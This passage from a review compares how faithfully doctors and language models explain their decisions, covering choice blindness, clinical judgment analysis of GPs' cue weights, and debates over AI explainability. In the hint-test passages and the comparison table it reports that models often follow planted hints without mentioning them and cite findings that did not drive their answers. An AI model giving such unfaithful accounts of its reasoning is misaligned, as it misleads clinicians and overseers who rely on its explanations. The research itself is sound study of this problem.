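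The recordings also left gaps, because the GPs most often just repeated information from the screen without saying whether it favored the drug. Two researchers independently coded some of the recordings and agreed on 92% of statements about direction and 94% about cues, so the coding was consistent. But the coding recorded only whether a GP said that smoking, for example, counted for or against the drug, not whether it changed the decision. Checking whether it did requires comparing the doctor's words with a statistical estimate of each cue's weight. The study was also about treatment, and doctors would probably have less to say about a diagnosis that depends on instant recognition.

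### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also give reasons for a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Participants then received the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

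Participants failed to report 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been their reason for choosing the other face. The researchers call the failure to report a swap *choice blindness*. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to resume the research that Nisbett and Wilson began.

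Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) got a similar result in a replication with 32 people in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, but what participants reported depended heavily on when they were asked. Participants reported only 16.9% of swaps immediately. By the end, after a general question about problems with the task, 75% of participants had reported at least one. Some of the late reports may have been guesses.

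Many participants may notice the swap and decide not to mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured people's pupils as they viewed swapped pictures. Their pupils widened, a sign of surprise, whether or not they reported the swap. This alone doesn't prove that they were aware of it, but participants also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they did not report. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people were more likely to speak up when the experimenter seemed unreliable. The 87% therefore probably exaggerates how often people lose track of their own choices. Even so, people who noticed the swap and politely went along with it could still justify a choice they had not made.

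No published experiment appears to have tested clinicians by swapping their diagnoses. The results for faces may not apply to diagnoses, because a diagnosis has consequences and draws on years of training. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also found that the effect depended strongly on how different the two options were. A doctor who had just diagnosed pneumonia would probably object to a chart listing heart failure, but might miss a swap between two similar skin conditions.

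### When the diagnosis shapes the findings

More direct evidence about doctors comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested whether an expected diagnosis changes the findings radiologists report. Four expert pediatric radiologists read 50 chest X-rays of children. Half the children had bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, and half were healthy. For each X-ray, the radiologists rated how likely bronchiolitis was and recorded which of five features of the disease they saw, such as overinflated lungs.

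The researchers added invented histories to the 26 X-rays that were hard to classify. For each one, two radiologists read that the child had a fever, a cough and rapid breathing, and the other two read that the child was well and having a routine check before surgery.

| Share of features reported on hard-to-classify X-rays | History of illness | History of good health |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy children | 28% | 14% |
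| Children with bronchiolitis | 32% | 34% |

A history of illness doubled the number of features that experts reported in healthy children but made no clear difference for sick ones. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* later described an increase of about 50% on both normal and abnormal X-rays, which does not match these experts' results. The original study was small, and when the researchers counted only the features that radiologists had marked as definitely present, the overall effect of the history was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09).

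An earlier experiment in the same paper supports the main finding without using any histories. Three radiologists read the 50 X-rays twice, a week apart, and were asked to record only the features, not a diagnosis. On 25 occasions, a radiologist changed exactly four of the five feature judgments between readings. In 20 of these, all four changes went in the same direction, either toward bronchiolitis or away from it. If the judgments were independent, this would have happened about three times. The radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression of each X-ray and judged the uncertain features to match it.

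This reverses the order that most explanations imply. A radiologist may say that overinflated lungs led to the diagnosis, when the radiologist saw overinflated lungs because they already suspected that diagnosis. Norman and colleagues do not consider this necessarily bad practice, because context can correct for a misleading image. For example, a heart may look enlarged only because the patient was turned to one side.

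Expecting a disease can also help doctors see signs that are really there. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000), experts and students looked at photographs that each showed a key sign of the patient's condition. They noticed more of these signs when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis. The suggestion helped them detect the signs and did not merely make them more willing to say that a sign was present. A doctor who finds a sign this way may be wrong about what first prompted the diagnosis, even though the patient does have the sign.

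### Hidden causes and invented reasons

The experiments support the claim that doctors cannot observe how they recognize a disease much better than the claim that doctors make up their reasons, though writers sometimes infer the second from the first. A doctor who recognizes shingles at a glance and then cites the band of blisters on one side of the body has probably inferred that reason, since the doctor has no record of how the recognition happened. The inference is probably also correct, because such a band distinguishes shingles from most other rashes.

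Later checks can also be real reasons for a diagnosis that began as a guess. A doctor might suspect a heart attack from the patient's appearance and then order a blood test that comes back abnormal. If a normal result would have made the doctor drop the idea, the abnormal result is part of the reason for the diagnosis. An explanation that cites only the test is incomplete because it leaves out the patient's appearance, but it is not wholly a post-hoc rationalization.

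To show that a doctor's reason is invented, researchers would need to alter the cited finding and see whether the diagnosis changes. The experiments on glimpsed mammograms and remembered skin cases did not do this. They show that doctors are likely to leave out some influences, especially resemblance to past patients and expectations set by a referral, but they cannot show how often the reasons doctors do give are false.

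### Reasoning in the clinical note

A clinical note is a poor record of how a doctor reached a diagnosis, because doctors write notes for other purposes. They use them to tell colleagues what they found and what should happen next, to justify tests and treatment to those who pay for or review care, and to protect themselves if a patient later sues. Luchins describes growing pressure on doctors to make their criteria explicit, coming from professional guidelines, the organizations that reimburse them, and patients who have read about their condition online.

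Findings that another person can check serve these purposes best. "Sudden breathlessness and a fast pulse two weeks after surgery" is useful to the next doctor and easy to defend in court. "She reminded me of a patient I saw in March" is less useful and harder to defend, even if that is how the doctor came to think of a clot. Norman and colleagues point out that doctors usually list the features first and then introduce the diagnosis with a phrase like "so I conclude". This convention also makes the features look like evidence that the doctor collected independently of the diagnosis.

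Comparing a doctor's note with a recording of the visit can show that the note includes an examination that never took place or a symptom the patient never mentioned, but it can't show what first made the doctor suspect the disease. A better test would have doctors think aloud during a case and write the note afterwards, while researchers vary some of the findings to see which ones change the diagnosis. Differences between what the doctors said and what they wrote would still need careful interpretation, because a doctor may leave a rejected hypothesis out of the note just to keep it short.

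A note can describe a patient accurately but leave out an influence that a colleague would want to know about. A radiologist might write "overinflated lungs, consistent with bronchiolitis" about a child whose lungs are overinflated. If the radiologist noticed this only because the referral mentioned a fever and cough, the next doctor may wrongly treat the X-ray as independent confirmation of the referral.

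## Doctors' stated reasons compared with their measured ones

Recordings of doctors thinking aloud show which facts they mention, but not how much each fact affects their decisions. *Clinical judgment analysis* estimates this from many decisions by the same doctor. The estimated weights the doctor gives to the cues (items of information about a patient) are the doctor's *tacit policy*. Researchers compare this with the *stated policy*, the weights the doctor claims to give.

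### How to measure a doctor's policy

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers write a large set of vignettes that all use the same cues, and vary each cue independently of the others. Older patients in the set are then no more likely than younger ones to have diabetes, for example.
2. The doctor makes a judgment about each patient, such as the chance of prescribing a drug, from 0% to 100%.
3. The researchers fit a separate regression equation to each doctor's judgments.
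4. They ask the doctor how much each cue mattered.

Varying the cues independently avoids a problem with the redaction tests on language models, where removing one finding often left others that pointed to the same disease. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis studies*, writes the regression as:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₖ + *e*

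*Y* is the doctor's judgment, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ are the values of the *k* cues, and *b*₀ is a constant. Each remaining *b* is the change in the predicted judgment when its cue rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. The last term, *e*, is the part of the judgment that the other terms don't predict, including the effect of the doctor's inconsistency.

A year of age and a unit of cholesterol are not comparable, so researchers convert each *b* into a *standardized weight*:

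*β*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ × (standard deviation of *X*ᵢ) / (standard deviation of *Y*)

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. A standardized weight of 0.4 means that when the cue rises by one standard deviation, the predicted judgment rises by 0.4 of a standard deviation. A weight of zero means the cue has no effect, and a negative weight means it counts against the drug. If the cues are uncorrelated, a cue with a weight of 0.4 accounts for about 16% (0.4²) of the variation in the doctor's judgments.

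The equation describes a doctor's decisions, not the thinking behind them, so two doctors who reason differently could have the same weights. It can still show whether a doctor has correctly identified what influenced those decisions.

### Prescribing drugs for high cholesterol

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, applied the method to 35 GPs in and around Plymouth, England. Each GP saw the same 130 invented patients with raised cholesterol, described by 13 cues, and clicked on a line to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The GPs were to assume the patients had already received the usual advice about diet and smoking.

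Immediately afterwards, a researcher described the two ends of each cue's range, one cue at a time, and asked which end would make the GP more likely to prescribe, or whether it made no difference. The GP then rated from 0 to 10 how much the cue had influenced the decisions.

The table shows seven of the cues. An effect counts as significant if an estimate that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the true weight is zero. The researchers had usable decisions from 33 GPs and interviews from 34.

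| Cue | Said it made them likelier to prescribe (of 34) | It significantly did (of 33) | Median rating of importance | Mean standardized weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Arteriosclerosis (hardened arteries) | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
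| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Male sex | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

The GPs said they had used about ten of the 13 cues on average, but only about four had a significant effect. They were right that cholesterol mattered most. But they rated diabetes and family history as equally important, although diabetes had more than twice the effect.

When Evans and colleagues plotted the GPs' ratings against the measured weights, the points formed a triangle. Cues rated near zero mostly had weights near zero. As the ratings rose, the weights spread out, with some large and many still close to zero. So a GP who claimed not to have used a cue was probably right, but one who claimed to have used a cue may have been wrong.

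The accuracy of the GPs' denials is less impressive than it sounds, because most cues had no significant effect. A GP who picked cues at random and denied using them would have been right roughly two-thirds of the time.

The GPs disagreed most openly about smokers. Nineteen said they were less likely to prescribe to a smoker, 11 said they were more likely to, and 4 said smoking made no difference. Smoking counted significantly against the drug in the decisions of 11 GPs and in favor of it in the decisions of 3. Some who counted it against the drug thought that treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient smoked. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit, or asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. These doctors gave reasons that many colleagues would reject, so a wish to look good can't fully explain the mismatch on other cues.

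Evans and colleagues suggest that the GPs knew the risk factors but could not weigh so many of them at once. The GPs may therefore have listed what they believed should matter, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts.

Harries's doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), which includes the Plymouth data, tested another explanation. She had 30 of the GPs judge more patients, but hid the value of each cue until the GP chose to reveal it. The GPs' earlier ratings matched how often they looked at each cue more closely than how much the cue changed their decisions. The published version, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), suggests that doctors know how much attention they give each piece of information.

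In that case, a doctor who says "I took her family history into account" may be truthfully reporting that they checked it. A colleague who takes this to mean that the family history affected the decision will often be wrong. The two explanations are compatible, since doctors presumably check what they believe should matter.

Hint tests usually find the opposite of these overstatements in language models, which often leave out something that changed their answer. But the two kinds of test allow different errors. The GPs went through a complete list of cues, so they were unlikely to forget one, and the study did not measure influences outside the list, such as the order of the patients.

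Harries also calculated how closely each GP's ratings matched the measured weights. The average correlation was about 0.65 for the cholesterol drugs and 0.7 for drugs to prevent migraine, where 1 is a perfect match. Matton and colleagues calculated a similar score for three language models, with results between 0.30 and 0.50. This does not show that doctors are more faithful than models, because the models had to explain themselves in free text rather than rate a list, and their cases contained overlapping findings.

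### Rheumatologists and heart specialists' patients

Doctors who assess rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, also give inaccurate accounts of how they weigh the evidence. Harries cites a 1986 study in which Kirwan and colleagues had 89 physicians judge 50 cases with ten cues each, then divide 100 points among the cues to show their importance. Weights estimated by regression from each physician's judgments accounted for an average of 73% of the variation in those judgments, but the weights the physicians stated accounted for 39%.

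A regression has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the weights that best fit the judgments. A model that gives every cue equal weight is a fairer comparison, and it accounted for 41%. It predicted the judgments of 49 of the 89 physicians better than their own stated weights did. Someone trying to predict these physicians' judgments would have done about as well by ignoring what they said about the cues' relative importance.

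*Clinical judgement analysis*, a related paper by Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, reports that rheumatologists have no common policy for judging whether the disease has changed. Some also applied their own policies inconsistently, so they disagreed with colleagues whose policies were similar. An inconsistent doctor has no single set of weights to report. Similarly, when a model's answers vary from run to run, there is no single answer to explain.

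Doctors can also fail to report an influence they would probably not defend. *Physicians' Tacit and Stated Policies for Determining Patient Benefit and Referral to Cardiac Rehabilitation* (Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 36 Canadian physicians read descriptions of 32 invented heart patients. The descriptions gave each patient's gender, age, type of heart procedure, motivation, and any muscle or joint pain. The physicians judged how much each patient would benefit from cardiac rehabilitation, a program for people recovering from heart surgery, and whether to refer them.

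Overall, the physicians judged women less likely than men to benefit, and the results suggest that about one in three physicians were unaware of their own gender bias. As in earlier studies, the physicians agreed more about how they made their judgments than about the judgments themselves.

This is the closest parallel among these studies to a language model that follows a hint without mentioning it. A physician who cites a woman's age and low motivation as the reasons for not referring her may be leaving out her gender. The "one in three" is a rough estimate, because 32 cases are few for measuring one physician's bias. Some physicians may also have known about their bias and not wanted to admit it.

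### A small weight is not a zero weight

Researchers often count a cue as unused if its weight is not statistically significant. Beckstead objects that the weight may be real but too small for the study to detect. In one of his examples, a judge rates 30 cases with six cues, and one cue has a standardized weight of 0.295, which is substantial but just short of significance. A study of that size would miss a real effect this large 58% of the time.

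The choice of significance threshold can also change the result. Beckstead cites a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe an antipsychotic drug on the basis of eight symptoms. The psychiatrists appeared to use an average of 2.4 symptoms at the usual 5% threshold, 1.9 at 1%, and 1.0 at 0.1%.

The objection applies to the Plymouth study too, though less strongly because it had 130 cases. If the 13 cues account for half the variation in a GP's judgments, a standardized weight would have to reach about 0.13 to be significant. For a GP whose true weight was 0.13, the estimate would fall below that threshold about half the time. So some of the 27 GPs for whom arteriosclerosis had no significant effect were probably using it a little.

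The average weights, which don't depend on a threshold, also show that the GPs overstated the importance of some cues. Cholesterol had more than four times the effect of arteriosclerosis and six times that of family history, but the GPs' median ratings for the three were 9, 6 and 7. The ratings need not be proportional to importance, but that could not explain why family history got the same rating as diabetes.

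The triangle also doesn't depend on which weights were significant, because Evans and colleagues plotted the weights themselves. Random error in the weights would scatter the points about equally at every rating, but the actual points spread out as the ratings rose. So it is fair to say that the GPs exaggerated the influence of several risk factors, but not that they ignored them.

### Recognizing a policy without being able to state it

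Doctors may know their policies but have trouble expressing them as numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested this with students who had rated potential roommates. The students tried to pick out their own measured policies from among several people's, and 35 of 77 succeeded. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 7 of 11 did. Reilly and Doherty concluded that people may have reasonable insight that they do not know how to express.

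Beckstead points out that the display may have made the task easier. Reilly and Doherty replaced every non-significant weight with a zero, and most students said they had used the zeros to find their own policy. A student who remembered ignoring one cue could rule out many alternatives without knowing how much the other cues had mattered.

Harries ran a similar test with the Plymouth GPs about ten months after they judged the patients. Each GP saw 12 bar charts of measured policies, including their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. The GPs then did the same with stated policies. If they had guessed, 25% would have included their own chart. For the cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 GPs found their measured policy and 18 found their stated one. For the migraine drugs, 12 of 30 found their measured policy and 12 found their stated one.

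The GPs recognized their measured policies about as often as their stated ones, although 30 GPs are too few to rule out a modest difference. They should have recognized the measured policy more often if they had known their real policies but stated them badly, and the stated policy more often if their statements had been right and the regression wrong.

The GPs could also have beaten chance without any insight beyond what they had stated, because their stated and measured policies were fairly similar. A GP who looked for the chart closest to the policy they believed they followed would often have picked the right one. In line with this, GPs who identified their measured policy had stated it only slightly more accurately than those who did not (average correlations of 0.68 and 0.63), and the difference could be due to chance.

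### Rules that a simple equation misses

A linear regression assumes that each step up in a cue has the same effect, regardless of the other cues, but doctors do not always decide that way. A couple of GPs told Harries that they were more likely to prescribe if a patient's diabetes was well controlled, but less likely if it was poorly controlled. The two effects could cancel out in the equation, making diabetes look irrelevant even though the GP was right to call it important.

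Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as comparing a statistical reconstruction of the policy a person used with a verbal reconstruction of the policy they think they used. A mismatch could therefore come from a fault in either reconstruction rather than from a lack of insight.

Harries tested several versions of this objection on 36 other GPs, from Cornwall. For 100 invented patients described by 12 cues, they judged how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug and, separately, the patient's risk of coronary heart disease. She then gave well-controlled and poorly controlled diabetes separate weights in the equation. The new equation fitted significantly better for 8 GPs on prescribing and 13 on risk, so some of them used diabetes in a way the simple equation had missed.

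But this did not explain why GPs overstated the importance of diabetes. On the risk task, 9 of the 13 GPs whose equations improved had overstated it, compared with 22 of the 23 whose equations did not improve. If the objection were right, overstatement should have been more common among the GPs whose equations improved. Separate weights for levels of high blood pressure, and an extra term for the combination of age and sex, did not explain the overstatements either. Harries could not rule out the objection completely, because doctors could be using countless other rules, but the tests she could run went against it.

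### Invented patients and real ones

Inventing patients whose cues vary independently makes the statistics simpler but the patients less realistic. Real patients who are overweight often have high blood pressure too, so a doctor might look at weight in one patient and blood pressure in the next, and usually reach the same decision. That doctor could reasonably call both cues important. But in a set of invented patients where the two are unrelated, each would have only a moderate effect on the doctor's decisions, and the doctor would seem to have overstated the importance of both.

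Unrealistic combinations of cues probably account for part of the mismatch. According to Harries, stated and measured weights agreed more closely in Reilly and Doherty's study when the cues were correlated as in real life, though the researchers had grouped related cues for that comparison, which may have improved the match. Harries also notes that the 1986 study of rheumatoid arthritis used correlated cues and still found poor insight, so unrealistic combinations cannot be the whole explanation.

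Doctors might also judge a written description differently from a patient they see in person. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis*, an early paper on "paper patients", compared the two. Assessments based on written descriptions had a correlation of 0.90 with assessments of the same patients in person. That is reassuring about the overall judgments, but doctors could reach similar judgments from different cues. In person, they can also see how ill a patient looks, which a list of cues leaves out.

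The length of the task is another concern. Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008), in *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement to study caregivers' medical decision behaviour*, reviewed 30 studies and cited a rule of thumb that a vignette should contain no more than six to eight cues. The Plymouth vignettes had 13, and judging 130 of them in a row would be tiring. Bachmann and colleagues say the evidence suggests that longer tasks make answers less reliable but do not bias the average. Fatigue might therefore have hidden some real effects in individual GPs, but it is unlikely to have changed the average weights much. The reviewers also say that more research is needed on whether people act in real life as they say they would in a hypothetical case.

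### From treatment to diagnosis

Most of these studies examined treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. In Bachmann and colleagues' review, 22 of the 30 studies covered treatment and only 11 covered diagnosis, with some covering both. The Plymouth GPs already knew that the patient had high cholesterol, the Canadian physicians knew about the heart procedure, and the rheumatologists were assessing a disease they had already identified. Doctors may find treatment decisions harder to describe than diagnoses because treatment also involves cost, side effects and the patient's wishes. But diagnosis may depend more on rapid recognition, which doctors cannot observe in themselves.

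Harries's risk task is somewhat closer to diagnosis, because the Cornish GPs judged only how likely the patient was to develop heart disease. They agreed with one another more about risk than about prescribing, but overstated the importance of cues in both tasks. So the mismatch can't be fully explained by cues that are medically important but have little bearing on whether to prescribe a drug.

In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) gave 102 physicians three scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses. In one, a patient's fatigue could be due to diabetes or depression. The physicians first read information that favored one diagnosis. They then read a series of neutral findings and rated how strongly each one supported either diagnosis, updating their own view as they went. Another 36 physicians rated the same findings in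 random order, outside the scenarios, to provide a baseline without a favored diagnosis.

Compared with this baseline, the first group rated neutral findings as supporting whichever diagnosis they already favored. The more strongly they believed in that diagnosis, the more they distorted the findings. The distortion was small, averaging 1.0 point on a 21-point scale for physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.8 points for the others.

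In the last scenario, the physicians then read the findings that the researchers had used to steer other physicians toward the rival diagnosis, so the evidence as a whole was balanced. Yet 56% of the physicians who had initially favored the first diagnosis still favored it. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that those who distorted the findings more were more likely to stay with their original diagnosis.

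A physician in this position could sincerely cite a neutral finding as a reason for diagnosing diabetes without mentioning the earlier suspicion that made it seem relevant. Similarly, the radiologists' reported findings shifted with the patient's history. Clinical judgment analysis would not detect this effect because it estimates one fixed weight for each cue, but here the weight depended on what the physician had read first.

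An early suspicion can also affect which facts a doctor collects. Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, found that family physicians' first impressions were strongly associated with their later diagnoses. The number of cancer-related questions they asked accounted for 29% of that effect. A physician who thinks of cancer early and asks about weight loss can later cite the answer as a reason for the diagnosis, while one who never thinks of cancer may not ask and can truthfully say that nothing in the record suggested it.

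## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than doctors

Doctors and language models can both give reasons that do not match what produced their decisions. Researchers have measured the two problems in such different ways that nobody can yet say which is worse.

### Comparing the evidence

| Type of evidence | Doctors | Models | Why the figures don't compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons stated but not used | Evans and colleagues: GPs said they used about 10 of 13 cues, but only about 4 had a significant effect | Afolabi and colleagues: removing a finding the model had cited changed the answer 10% to 12% of the time | The GPs' cues varied independently, but the findings in the models' cases overlapped |
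| Influences used but not stated | Beckstead and colleagues: about one in three physicians seemed unaware of their own gender bias | Linzmayer and Elhadad: 64% of GPT-5.4's answers that matched a planted hint did not mention it | One figure counts people and the other counts answers |
| Power to predict decisions | Kirwan and colleagues: stated weights accounted for 39% of the variation in physicians' judgments, and equal weights for 41% | Mayne and colleagues: explanations removed 11% to 37% of observers' errors | The physicians had already made the judgments, but the observers predicted answers to new cases |

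The doctors mostly rated items on a list, which makes it easy to claim too much, while the models mostly wrote free text, which makes it easy to leave something out.

Researchers have tested both doctors and models by comparing the factors they cite with those that affected their decisions, and by planting misleading context, such as an invented history for radiologists or a hint for models. But researchers have edited written reasoning and altered internal activity only in models, and no one seems to have tested whether a doctor's explanation helps a colleague predict that doctor's next diagnosis.

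No published study appears to have given doctors and models the same cases and checked both sets of explanations by the same method, though two studies from 2026 come close.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models to assess invented cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions. They rated how well each person functioned and decided whether the person needed long-term care. The researchers moved the negative information to the start of some cases, and in others replaced a neutral or happy photograph with an unhappy one. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models, so the study found no influence that an explanation could have omitted. The changes may have been too subtle, and the samples were small.

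The participants also explained how they defined "basic life needs". Most physicians described bodily needs and self-care, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. On average, the psychologists granted support in 5.4 of their ten cases and the physicians in 3.7, which fits those definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition, but how often it granted support did not reflect this. Communication may be a criterion that the model stated but did not use, though this is one definition from one model.

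In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 25 US physicians and 12 models the same 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician or model gave to the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

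ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = Σᵥ *w*ᵥΔᵥ

Here *p* is how often the physician or model chose the first option. Δᵥ is positive if that option serves value *v* better than the other option does, and negative if it serves it worse. The researchers estimate the weight *w*ᵥ. Eight of the models had an overall pattern of weights within the range found among the physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

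Chandak and colleagues did half of a clinical judgment analysis. They measured the weights of doctors and models in the same way, but did not ask either group to state its weights. The measured weights also depend on how people label the cases. When other physicians relabeled which values each option served, the ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models.

### The argument for equal standards

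In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that regulators often ask machines to explain their decisions more fully than any person could. They criticize a 2018 UK House of Lords committee report that opposed using AI for decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless the AI could fully explain them. Judges and officials give reasons for their decisions, but nobody expects those reasons to describe what happened in their brains.

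Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining behavior by physical makeup, by design, and by beliefs and goals. People nearly always explain one another by beliefs and goals, as in "she stayed home because she is saving for a house". Zerilli and colleagues want similar explanations for machine decisions, which should include the factors that counted, how much each counted, and what would have changed the outcome. They support a right to such explanations and think that standards should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding. They would also accept stricter rules for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people.

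Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which is doubtful because doctors and models could both be too opaque. If doctors often misreport how they reached a diagnosis, that could be a reason to check doctors more, and it doesn't make a model's false explanation safer.

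Other critics argue that explaining a machine by its "beliefs" can leave out what matters most. Before the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, an automatic system pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. The system did, in a sense, "believe" the nose was too high, but engineers also needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Because people can inspect and change a machine's design much more easily than a brain, these critics hold them more responsible for the machine's faults. They think designers should make a system as transparent as they reasonably can.

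The critics also point out that a neural network may rely on combinations of pixels that match no human concept. If it does, an explanation in ordinary terms might be false, and nobody could check it.

The point about design is convincing for investigations after an accident, but it is harder to apply to language models, because researchers can trace how a model reached its answer in only some cases. The point about untranslatable features also needs adjusting for language models. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) describes medical AI explanations such as highlighted text or a table of the measurements that counted toward the answer. A language model writes its own explanation in familiar medical terms, so a reader may not suspect that anything is missing.

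Both sides of this debate mainly address how deep an explanation should go, whereas faithfulness concerns whether it is true. Zerilli and colleagues' standard already requires an explanation to report which factors counted. A model's explanation fails that standard if it attributes a diagnosis to a patient's normal cholesterol when the diagnosis depended on his age. A regulator could therefore accept their argument and still reject many of the explanations that models now give. Many of the Plymouth GPs' ratings would also fail that standard.

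### Whether accuracy can replace explanation

Holm (2023) distinguishes two views on when doctors may rely on opaque AI. The *Explanation View*, which Holm defends, requires that doctors have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output. The *Validation View* requires only that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability.

Supporters of the Validation View point out that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system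 because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument against requiring an explanation regardless of the drawbacks. But doctors who prescribe lithium know that its mechanism is uncertain, and they may not know that a model's confidently worded reasons are unreliable. The comparison therefore supports using an accurate model that gives no reasons more than it supports using one that gives false reasons.

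Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the process. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. In symbols, their central claim is roughly:

*P*(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > *P*(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that was right by luck)

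It is hard to show that a system is reliable and has not just been lucky. Durán and Jongsma use four kinds of evidence for this. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result is only an artifact of how they built the model, review the system's record of successes and failures, and consult experts.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods solve the problem. A second program that explains what an opaque program did is also opaque, so there is no more reason to trust it. The same is true when a language model explains itself. But a perturbation test avoids this difficulty because it checks the explanation without relying on any program's account.

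The paper is not entirely consistent about transparency. Its abstract says computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but a later passage calls transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Treating transparency as one useful kind of evidence makes more sense.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a trustworthy result is enough to justify treatment. For example, a system might correctly warn that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor would start antibiotics at once, while another would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues accept some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments but still see reasons for fear.

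Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, presents computational reliabilism as an externalist theory, meaning that a belief can be justified by facts the believer cannot inspect. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, reply that an assessment of reliability must include the people who use the system and the ethical stakes. For example, a model that diagnoses well from complete notes may do worse when a tired junior doctor types in three symptoms. Schmidt and Blatt add that if the result is to guide action, users also need a justification they can access themselves, which usually requires institutions to divide up the work of checking.

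Validation can also fail to catch misuse of a system. Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The rating matched the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma.

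Supporters of the Validation View reply that a hospital should use a system only for the exact task on which it has proved accurate. That is sensible, but someone has to notice when the task has changed. More accuracy tests on the same records would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions matched the records. People noticed it by finding out what the network had learned about asthma. They could have found this out without a written explanation, by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall.

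### Training, licenses and liability

Doctors train for years and need a license to practice. Colleagues can question their decisions, and patients can sue them. Society therefore doesn't rely only on doctors' explanations, which is one reason to tolerate imperfect ones. For a model, the nearest equivalent of training and licensing is testing before release and monitoring afterwards. This difference supports testing models' outcomes more strictly, but it doesn't mean their explanations must be more faithful than doctors' explanations.

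Zerilli and colleagues say that liability does not justify stricter transparency for machines. They argue that penalties exist because people can have bad motives, and that machines do not need penalties. But liability also gives someone a duty to find out what went wrong and to compensate the patient. If a model contributes to a missed case of sepsis, investigators need the exact input, model version and settings to try to reproduce the error. The model's own account of its reasoning would be weak evidence. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain.

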